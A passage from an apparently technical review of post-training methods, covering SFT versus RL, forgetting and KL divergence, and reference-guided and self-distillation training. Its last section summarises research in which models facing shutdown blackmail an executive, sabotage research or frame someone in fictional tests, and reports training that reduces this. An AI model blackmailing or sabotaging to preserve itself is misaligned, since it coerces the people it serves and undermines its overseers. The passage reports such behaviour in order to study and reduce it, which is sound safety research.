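Chen and colleagues also found this advantage for RL. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown, then tested them on the other tasks. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated the solutions used for SFT. The table shows the gain on the target task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

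| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler RL method that doesn't compare answers within a group learned less but forgot little in most cases. The paper concludes, as Shenfeld and colleagues do, that on-policy data is the main protection against forgetting.

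However, KL predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, where its correlation with the drop was 0.52 across all models, methods and tasks. This is partly because the tasks were pooled. In the two smaller models, KL was at least 15 times as high on Countdown as on the other tasks, without a similar difference in forgetting. But even within a single task, a higher KL didn't always mean more forgetting. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 70B model's solutions to MMLU led to a KL of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points, while training it on its own solutions led to a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points.

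That last result does not fit the theory well. In the second case, Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each problem from the untrained model and kept the correct ones. By the argument about discarding wrong answers, this data comes from the correct distribution closest to the base model, so it should behave like the oracle data in ParityMNIST. It probably doesn't because five long answers are too few to represent a distribution over texts well, whereas a few labels are enough for a distribution over ten digits. A model trained twice on the same five answers can learn their exact wording. Sheikh's experiments support this explanation, since repeating a model's own solutions made it fragile and using each solution once did not. When Chen and colleagues sampled new answers at the start of every epoch, SFT reached the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

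Other tests of the KL law have also given mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset of new facts, but often a negative one on a biomedical dataset. Each correlation comes from only six training runs. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), both safety and helpfulness fell as KL from the base model grew. Larger models lost less, unlike in the chemistry runs by Shenfeld and colleagues, where size didn't improve the trade-off.

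On-policy training may not prevent forgetting by itself. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models trained on one task after another forgot little with RL but heavily with SFT. However, RL's advantage also depended on starting from a large pretrained model and training only a small set of added weights.

### Old and new behaviour as separate modes

The usual intuition about KL divergence is that RL should cause more forgetting than SFT. SFT minimises forward KL, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to something in the target distribution, so the model tends to spread its probability widely. RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, which lets the model concentrate on one part of the target and ignore the rest.

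Chen and colleagues examined this puzzle using one bell curve for the old behaviour and another for the new. When the model was a single curve, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than reverse KL, as intuition suggested. By the time the model had learned 90% of the new behaviour, its overlap with the old had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. When the model had two curves, forward KL moved probability away from the old curve, reducing its overlap with the old behaviour by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the other curve to the new target and left the old one almost intact. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new target was far enough away.

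Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analysed this setting mathematically. Let $p_o$ be the old behaviour, $p_n$ the new behaviour and $\alpha$ the share of the old that an ideal model would keep. The target and the model are

$$p_\alpha=\alpha p_o+(1-\alpha)p_n,\qquad q_\beta=\beta p_o+(1-\beta)p_n$$

The model already knows both behaviours perfectly and only has to learn the share $\beta$. SFT on new data alone minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,q_\beta)$. If the two behaviours never overlap, this is

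$$\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,q_\beta)=\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

SFT removes the old behaviour completely, because any probability $\beta$ that the model keeps on it makes the new data less likely. The loss is 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.1 and zero when it is 0. Mixing old examples into the training data preserves the old behaviour. If they make up 10% of the data, the loss is lowest when $\beta$ is 0.10.

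For RL, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p_\alpha)$, which is lowest when $\beta=\alpha$. They also prove that learning the new behaviour hardly disturbs an old one that is already correct, as long as the two are far apart. The disturbance shrinks with the factor $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of the two curves. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

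If the old behaviour rarely appears in the samples, RL can still lose it by chance. When $\beta$ is 1%, a batch of 64 answers has about a 53% chance of containing none of it. Replacing 5% of the batch, on average, with old examples reduces that chance to about 2%, and reweighting the samples keeps the objective the same.

This comparison gives RL a large advantage because only its target includes the old behaviour. Reverse KL towards the new behaviour alone would erase the old one too, so the theorem supports including old behaviour in the target more than it supports using reverse KL. In practice, a KL penalty can supply such a target, but RL forgot little in most experiments even without one. The theoretical model also leaves out prompts. A language model can abandon an old way of answering chemistry questions without changing how it answers requests for a poem, and most forgetting benchmarks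 use prompts that are similarly unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

### Updates only where the model can learn

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven sets of questions about images, one after another, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. After the last set, accuracy on each set was on average 10.4 points below its best level with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. The score on MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge test, fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT and rose to 48.3% with GRPO. SFT on all seven sets at once still lowered the score to 33.2%, so most of the drop didn't come from learning the tasks in sequence.

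The comparison doesn't control for how much each method learned. On questions about medical images, SFT raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it only to 41.3%. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high. RL may therefore have caused less forgetting partly because it changed the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models at equal accuracy.

Lai and colleagues found that neither the KL penalty nor chain-of-thought reasoning explained why RL preserved performance on the seven tasks. Without the penalty, average accuracy was almost the same (59.5% against 60.0%). However, training became unstable and needed restarts, and the score on a test of whether the model describes objects that aren't in the image fell from 86.6% to 74.2% when the model reasoned before answering.

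One proposed explanation is that RL changes the model selectively, since GRPO does not update it on problems that it always or never solves. SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer every time.

Some of the evidence goes against this. When Lai and colleagues removed the problems the model could not solve before training, forgetting increased from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although they argue that these problems add little except noise. Chen and colleagues also found severe forgetting after SFT on the model's own correct answers, which uses only problems the model has solved at least once.

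Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. both present their results as evidence against Lai et al. But the simpler RL methods they tested also make no update when every answer is wrong. Their experiments rule out a special role for negative examples or comparison within a group. They don't separate the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of making no update on problems it can't solve, because on-policy RL with a 0-or-1 reward does both.

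### Abilities that SFT builds and then loses

SFT can also erode an ability it has just taught. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the card-game experiment by Chu and colleagues but tested many checkpoints during training. Accuracy under the new card values peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. RL recovered much of the loss but generally did not exceed the early peak.

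In an earlier draft of the study, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.2-11B's score on the game peaked at 17.5%, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT and rose to 15.4% after RL. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 19.7% to 17.1% and then returned to 19.7%. With 234 test hands, Llama's fall amounts to 20 hands and Qwen's to only six, and a fall of six could easily be chance. The researchers also chose the peak by its score under the new rule, which makes the peak look somewhat better than it is.

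RL helped only from some checkpoints, which for Llama were roughly those that solved 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Jin and colleagues explain that RL needs both successes and failures to learn from. This fits Chu and colleagues' earlier finding that RL could not rescue a model after too much SFT.

They looked for the same pattern in a more realistic setting, where SFT on long reasoning solutions was followed by RL on mathematics. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent.

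| Test | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six OOD tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |

After RL, the average score nearly recovered, but instruction following, which had fallen the most, barely improved. Much of the recovery came from knowledge tests, where the model ended up above its earlier peak. Zhu and colleagues also found that RL on mathematics didn't repair instruction following after SFT. Performance doesn't always peak early in SFT, since longer training reversed an initial decline in the experiments by Ren and colleagues.

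### Why change on one task harms another

The KL law uses only prompts from the new task, yet it predicts losses on prompts not used in training. A model with separate parameters for each task could change completely on chemistry without forgetting anything else. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that small drift on the old task's texts limits forgetting of that task, but adds that limiting drift on the new task prevents forgetting only when the two tasks' data are close enough. By that argument, the law should fail when the tasks are sufficiently different.

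In Shenfeld and colleagues' ParityMNIST experiment, individual updates that caused a larger KL change on the digits also tended to point in a direction that made the network worse at recognising clothing. This locates the damage in particular training steps but doesn't explain why the two tasks depend on the same weights. The researchers suggest interference between representations or limited capacity as possible causes, and leave the question open.

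Jin and colleagues looked for a cause in the weights. They split weight matrices into directions (singular vectors) and a strength for each direction (singular values). The strengths hardly changed during SFT or RL, while restoring the directions from an earlier checkpoint brought back much of the earlier behaviour. This result was almost bound to happen, because if the strengths barely change, restoring all the directions comes close to restoring the earlier weights. The directions also rotated by similar amounts after SFT and after RL, so the amount of rotation doesn't explain why one would cause more forgetting than the other.

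The experiments that measured KL in language models only went up to about 14 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the law holds for much larger models. A direct test of how KL on the new task relates to forgetting would hold that KL constant and vary how much the new task has in common with the old ones. If forgetting changed, KL on the new task would be only a proxy for damage to the parts of the model that the tasks share.

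## Using reference solutions without copying them

Since a model learns nothing from RL on problems it never solves, researchers have looked for ways to use reference solutions without training the model to reproduce them. They usually put the reference in the prompt. The model then uses it to correct, rewrite or score its own work, and the training text stays close to what the model would have written anyway.

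### Correcting one step of a failed attempt

Intervention Training, which Yang and colleagues introduced in *InT*, starts with a failed attempt by the model. The same model then receives the problem, the reference solution and the attempt, and checks each step against the reference to find the first critical error, which is a false statement or invalid inference that the attempt doesn't later correct. It writes one replacement step that points towards the solution without stating the answer. The model is trained with SFT on the original attempt up to the error, followed by the replacement step and nothing more, and then with ordinary RL.

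One problem in the paper asks for the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating cycle. In step 14 of its failed attempt, the model wrote that a sequence with finitely many different blocks must eventually repeat, and it later answered that the number is infinite. After checking the reference solution, it replaced step 14 with a suggestion to consider sequences of 0s and 1s, and named the Fibonacci word. This sequence begins 0100101001 and never settles into a cycle, yet it has only $k+1$ different blocks of length $k$. For example, its blocks of length two are 01, 10 and 00. The training text for this problem is the first 13 steps of the original attempt, followed by the suggestion.

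The suggested step reveals too much. It passed the model's own check because it doesn't contain the correct answer, 2,026, but setting $k$ to 2,025 gives that answer immediately. When an attempt succeeds after a replacement step like this one, the model may have worked out little for itself.

Replacement steps help the model solve problems it otherwise fails. Yang and colleagues tested them on the 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The model solved 29 of them at least once when it continued from its wrong step, and 80 when it continued from the replacement. It solved 47 when the replacement steps were written without the reference solution, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the reference.

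Stopping after the replacement step also matters. On another set of 235 problems, the model solved 202 after SFT on these partial texts, but only 111 when the texts continued to a correct final answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that a complete solution narrows the range of continuations the model explores later. Leaving out the beginning of the attempt also hurt (162 solved), perhaps because the model then starts its solutions differently and the correction no longer fits.

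### Familiar training text and results after RL

Yang and colleagues ranked several sources of training text by their average NLL under the base model. From most to least familiar, the order was:

1. Intervention Training's partial texts
2. complete solutions that the model had rewritten with the help of the reference
3. solutions by DeepSeek-R1
4. reference solutions by people or by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model

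After SFT, the models' pass@k scores closely followed the same order. Intervention Training was almost bound to come first because the model wrote most of the text without help. A replacement step usually has fewer than 200 tokens, while a whole attempt averages nearly 7,000. The sources also differ in length and completeness, and the paper notes that the correlation isn't necessarily causal. One possible mechanism is that SFT on unfamiliar text spread the model's next-token predictions more widely, which made its attempts more random when RL began.

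The table shows the results after RL, all in percent. Scores are pass@1 for the first two tests and pass@8 for the next two. The last column is the average reward on the training problems.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Mean of four tests | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68 | 41.61 | 26.24 | 20.79 | 25.1 | 5.53 |
| RL | 23.46 | 46.46 | 35.21 | 22.72 | 32.0 | 13.47 |
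| RL with hints in the prompt | 16.89 | 47.27 | 33.34 | 22.23 | 29.9 | 23.06 |
| SFT on references, then RL | 11.56 | 27.45 | 25.19 | 20.51 | 21.2 | 19.07 |
| SFT on rewritten solutions, then RL | 15.53 | 38.65 | 36.72 | 23.93 | 28.7 | 23.19 |
| Intervention Training, then RL | 25.62 | 49.77 | 36.16 | 28.22 | 34.9 | 28.83 |

SFT on the reference solutions followed by RL earned a higher training reward than RL alone, but the resulting model scored far below the base model on HMMT, a student competition. It had improved on its training problems but become worse at new ones. The averages in the paper partly hide this because they include the training reward. On the average of the four tests alone, only Intervention Training beat plain RL. The model had written the rewritten solutions itself, so familiar wording wasn't enough to beat plain RL.

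The lead over plain RL is about three points on average. On IMO-AnswerBench it is 2.2 points, which is less than one problem on a 40-problem test. The training pool also included other problems from that benchmark. All four tests contain difficult mathematics, so the results show better performance on harder problems but do not show transfer to another subject.

### Complete solutions written with a hint

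*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* gives the model part of a human-written solution as a hint and has it write its own solution from the beginning. It then trains the model on its correct solutions, including those written without a hint. Training uses only problems that the model solved in fewer than 4 of 16 attempts.

The experiments began with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME and BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems. SFT on the human solutions gave substantially lower accuracy than SFT on the guided solutions, both before and after RL. Both kinds of training drew on human solutions, so a lack of correct information can't explain the poor results from copying.

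SFT on the model's unguided solutions alone was also weaker than the guided version. It made RL improve faster at first, but the final scores were lower on all three tests. On BeyondAIME, they were also lower than with RL alone. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the hints that it could not easily find by itself.

These results are more favourable to complete solutions than those of Yang and colleagues, who found that SFT on rewritten solutions followed by RL did worse than RL alone. Both teams started from the same model, but the prompt for rewriting contained the whole reference and a failed attempt, while the prompt for guided solutions contained only part of the reference. The guided data also included unguided successes. Any of these differences could explain why only one method worked.

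### Why a high SFT score can mislead

When SFT is preparation for RL, the score after RL is the one that matters. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT and then RL, and found that the score after SFT often predicts the final score poorly. In one set of runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in final scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

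Repeated training on the same solutions causes part of the mismatch between scores after SFT and scores after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct kept improving for four epochs of SFT, but epochs beyond the second did not raise its score after RL. SFT greatly improved Qwen3-4B-Base's score, but the model's score after RL fell as SFT went on. Some repetition helped, since in most experiments two epochs on half the data beat one epoch on all of it, both before and after RL.

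Choosing the shortest solutions had a similar effect. They are closer to what the model already writes, so SFT scores rose quickly, but RL then raised them less than it did after SFT on solutions of varied length.

Pass@k with a large $k$ is a better predictor. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first has the higher pass@1, but RL can't improve it, because all its attempts at each problem get the same reward. The second has both successes and failures to learn from on every problem, and its pass@64 is almost 100%.

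Kang and colleagues compared models trained on different selections of solutions. Pass@1 had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the final score, while pass@64 had a correlation of 0.94 with Llama and 0.98 with Mistral. The loss on held-out solutions worked nearly as well for choosing the number of epochs and examples, but it isn't a fair way to compare datasets with different styles. Intervention Training raised the model's pass@k before RL at every tested $k$ from 16 to 1,024, on small samples of training and test problems.

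### Software errors in comparisons with SFT

Other methods use reference solutions during RL. LUFFY adds a stronger model's solution to the model's own attempts, ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT, and Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a reference solution to continue. SRFT combines the SFT and RL losses in every batch, and HPT switches between them depending on how many attempts succeed. Their developers reported better results than SFT followed by RL. But *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) found that errors in widely used training software had weakened many of the SFT baselines.

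The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit into memory. Training software often splits a batch of examples into parts and adds up their gradients before it updates the model. With one memory-saving setting, only the first part's gradient reached the optimiser, which calculates the update, so a model would learn from only one part of a batch split into eight.

The other error was that some programs averaged the loss within each part and then averaged the results, which gave too much weight to tokens in parts with few tokens. Suppose one part has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.2, and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is about 0.27, but this calculation gives 0.60.

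Fixing both errors raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0%, and the DeepSpeed fix alone raised it to 53.4%. SRFT's published baseline was weak for another reason, which was that it used a learning rate ten times lower than the other studies did. The next table compares the corrected results with the scores the other methods' developers reported, in percent. The out-of-domain average covers two science tests and one general knowledge test.

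| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics tests | Three OOD tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |

SFT followed by RL is now clearly ahead in mathematics, but SRFT still has the best out-of-domain average. With Llama-3.1-8B, SFT followed by RL has a much larger lead in mathematics, at 43.7% against 21.5% for the best of the other methods. Limozin and colleagues didn't test whether the other methods would add anything if they started from a properly trained SFT model.

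RL also corrected much of the weakness that SFT left outside mathematics. The model scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond after SFT, no better than guessing among four options, and 40.6% after RL. RL used only mathematical problems, so it probably didn't teach the model much science. It may instead have helped the model finish its answers, since RL made responses shorter and the test cut them off at 8,192 tokens.

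This success for SFT followed by RL is compatible with the poor result Yang and colleagues got from reference solutions, because the two studies used different data and models. Limozin and colleagues used about 46,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and their starting models had far more to learn about competition mathematics. Yang and colleagues trained an already strong model on roughly a thousand solutions, mostly human-written summaries. Long worked reasoning can give a weaker model a good start for RL, while short solutions may disrupt a stronger model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues also ran SFT with LLaMA-Factory, one of the affected programs, but the DeepSpeed error occurs only with the memory-saving setting. If the error did occur, it would have weakened SFT for both Intervention Training and the reference solutions.

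### A teacher with the demonstration in its prompt

Intervention Training and hinted solutions both use SFT on a fixed collection of texts. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) has no fixed texts and needs no reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use two copies of one model. The student receives only the prompt $x$ and writes a response. The teacher receives the prompt and a demonstration $c$, which is a reference solution, with an instruction to answer in its own way. The software then calculates how likely the teacher would have been to write each token of the student's response, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. The loss is

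$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

Suppose the demonstration is "Observe 12 + 5 = 17" and the student writes "So 12 + 5 = 18". The student gave "18" a probability of 0.5, but the teacher, a copy of the same model with the right answer in its prompt, gives it only 0.01. The token "18" therefore adds $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, to the loss. If the student and teacher give "So" a similar probability, that token adds almost nothing, and training does little to make the student write "Observe" instead. Ordinary SFT would train the student to write both "Observe" and "17".

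The formula uses reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with forward KL at each token. Training is on-policy with either one because the student generates the responses. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher gave weaker results, and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three separate tasks. The table gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on six benchmarks of abilities the model already had, both in percent. It also includes DFT, which gives less weight to unlikely tokens, and a method that follows SFT with on-policy distillation from the original model on general prompts.

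| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then distillation from the original | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT had the highest accuracy on every new task and lost at most one point of earlier ability on average, but it still caused some forgetting on individual tests. After chemistry training, accuracy in following instructions (IFEval) fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT and to 35.3% with SFT. The researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, which may make SFT look somewhat worse than necessary, since gentler settings might have reduced its forgetting.

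Part of the benefit came from the teacher and part from on-policy training. On the tool-use task, SFT on responses written by the teacher did better than SFT on the original demonstrations but didn't match SDFT.

SDFT also did well at teaching new facts, but there it had more information than SFT. The training questions came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. SFT trained on questions and answers, while the SDFT teacher also had the relevant article in its prompt. On questions that used the facts indirectly, SFT scored 80% and SDFT 98%. On direct questions under strict marking, they scored 80% and 89%. SDFT's strict score fell to 75% when the teacher had the article without the answer. It was lower still when the teacher had only the answer, so SDFT did worse than SFT on direct questions when both had the same information.

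Demonstrations without reasoning are less harmful under SDFT because the student doesn't copy their short form. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes long reasoning before its answers, on medical answers without reasoning. SFT lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened the average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, and its responses averaged 4,180 tokens.

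The method depends on how well the model can use a demonstration in its prompt. In chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3B model, but beat it by four points with a 7B model and by seven with a 14B model. It also needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. Turning a model that doesn't reason at length into one that does was difficult, because the teacher doesn't reason at length either. The student can also copy phrases that make sense only with the teacher's prompt, such as "Based on the text...". Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented this.

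### Collapse over a sequence of tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on all three tasks in sequence, and with SDFT it kept each skill while learning the next. A related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), gave much worse results in a longer sequence. In SDPO, the teacher's prompt contains extra information such as a correct solution or feedback. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared SDPO with the RL method GRPO in *Denser ≠ Better*, training models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order.

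SDPO learned the first task faster than GRPO. With a frozen teacher, it raised accuracy on AIME problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. But after all four tasks, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, performance fell to near zero after the third task. After all four tasks, the GRPO model scored higher than the original model in every category.

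Some of the damage came from how the teacher changed. If the student develops a bad habit, a fast-moving teacher soon develops it too and then reinforces it at every token. When trained on mathematics alone, the model with the fast-moving teacher averaged 65.3% on five tests. Updating the teacher by an equivalent amount once every ten steps raised the average to 71.8%, and freezing it permanently gave 71.9%.

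Wang and colleagues also prove that on-policy text doesn't guarantee a small change to the model. As *RL's Razor* argues, RL tends to stay close to the base model, but a teacher with a particular solution in its prompt may favour that solution over others that are equally correct. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model, $\pi_T$ the policy that the teacher's predictions define, and $\pi^\dagger$ the policy closest to the base model with the same success rate as $\pi_T$. Then

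$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi^\dagger)\ge 0$$

In the earlier example, the base model answers A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, and both A and B are correct. The closest policy that is always correct has a divergence of 0.51 nats from the base model. If the demonstration uses B, the teacher might answer A and B equally often. The teacher would also always be correct, but its divergence from the base model would be 0.80 nats. The extra 0.29 is the teacher's divergence from the closest correct policy.

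The same argument applies to SDFT. On the tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the teacher diverged from the base model by 0.68 nats and an SFT-trained model by 1.26. Self-distillation can therefore require a smaller change than SFT but a larger one than RL. The theorem doesn't explain why SDPO collapsed in one sequence of tasks while SDFT remained stable in another. The two experiments also used different starting models.

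### Less exploration in reasoning models

A teacher that already has the solution is also unlikely to write "wait" or try another approach. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects models that rely on long reasoning. They trained five such models on mathematical problems, with full solutions in the teacher's prompt, and measured average accuracy on three competitions.

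| Model | Before training (%) | After self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 |

All five models got worse, though OLMo only slightly. The declines appeared mainly when the models could write more than 30,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they reached an answer sooner.

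Training responses were at most 4,096 tokens long, which alone might have discouraged long reasoning. To check, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher and kept the same limit. Average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher's prompt left out the solution but fell to 35.0% when the prompt included it, so the short training responses can't explain the whole loss. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

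The harm may arise because a teacher that can see the solution discourages the student from reconsidering its work. In one response that ended with a wrong answer, the student had written "But wait". The teacher with the solution gave "wait" a probability about 144 times lower than the student did, so training pushed against reconsidering in a case where the student needed to. In the experiment with the larger teacher, use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 per 1,000 tokens when the teacher had the solution, but hardly changed when it didn't.

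This may not be the main cause of the lower accuracy. Across the five self-distilled models, the number of words signalling backtracking per 1,000 tokens fell by only about 2.5%, and Kaur and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link. They also found that Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy when they turned its long reasoning off during training and back on for the test.

The improvement that Shenfeld and colleagues found with Olmo-3-7B-Think is compatible with these losses. They tested the model on the medical task it had trained on, where its responses averaged under 5,000 tokens. In the mathematics experiments, responses of that length didn't get worse either.

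## Demonstrations of safe behaviour

Developers also use SFT to teach a model how to behave, for example when a user asks for help with a crime. The reference responses for such cases often have no final answer to check. As with worked solutions, many rules can fit the same demonstrations. A model trained not to blackmail people in office stories may have learned to avoid coercion in general, or only to avoid blackmail in that kind of story.

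### Good conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that a company plans to shut it down and that the person in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

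Kutasov and colleagues tried to train a related model, Claude Sonnet 4, out of such behaviour. They generated scenarios with the same structure as the tests, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They sampled the model's own responses, used another model to discard those that took the unethical option, and ran SFT on about 10,000 of the rest (30 million tokens). The average rate of misconduct in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

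Unfamiliar wording can't explain this weak result, because the model had written the responses itself. It had also avoided misconduct in 78% of test runs before training, so many of the demonstrations probably repeated what it would have done anyway. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* likewise reports that filtering undesirable responses out of SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

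Kutasov and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt when they sampled responses, and deleted it before training. The most effective instruction was to oppose deception, be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. The model still avoided the unethical option in every training example, but it now discussed its values and obligations more. SFT on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. The results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

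The method resembles self-distillation because it trains the model to behave without an instruction as it first behaved with one. The model's separate thinking mode was off, so its reasons were part of the visible response. The datasets also differ in degree. In an example from the original data, the model rejects sabotage and says why, but writes more about its assigned task than about ethics.

### From giving advice to acting

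In another dataset, of only 3 million tokens, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The model declines to recommend a threshold and suggests ways to speed up approval. It takes no actions itself in these conversations, whereas in the tests it works alone with software tools. Even so, this dataset worked as well as the 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests.

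The model trained on advice also had the best overall score of those compared on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve results on this assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those scenarios.

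The advice data worked only after a final revision, in which Claude rewrote each response while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The unrevised responses were already advice about ethical problems, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so the topic alone did little. The revision could have changed both the advice and the reasons given for it, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

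Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, misconduct rose when they gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. They also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, with no demonstrations for the test scenarios. After general chat training, its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. Models that started with such training kept their advantage through later RL.

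### A formatting rule in one sentence

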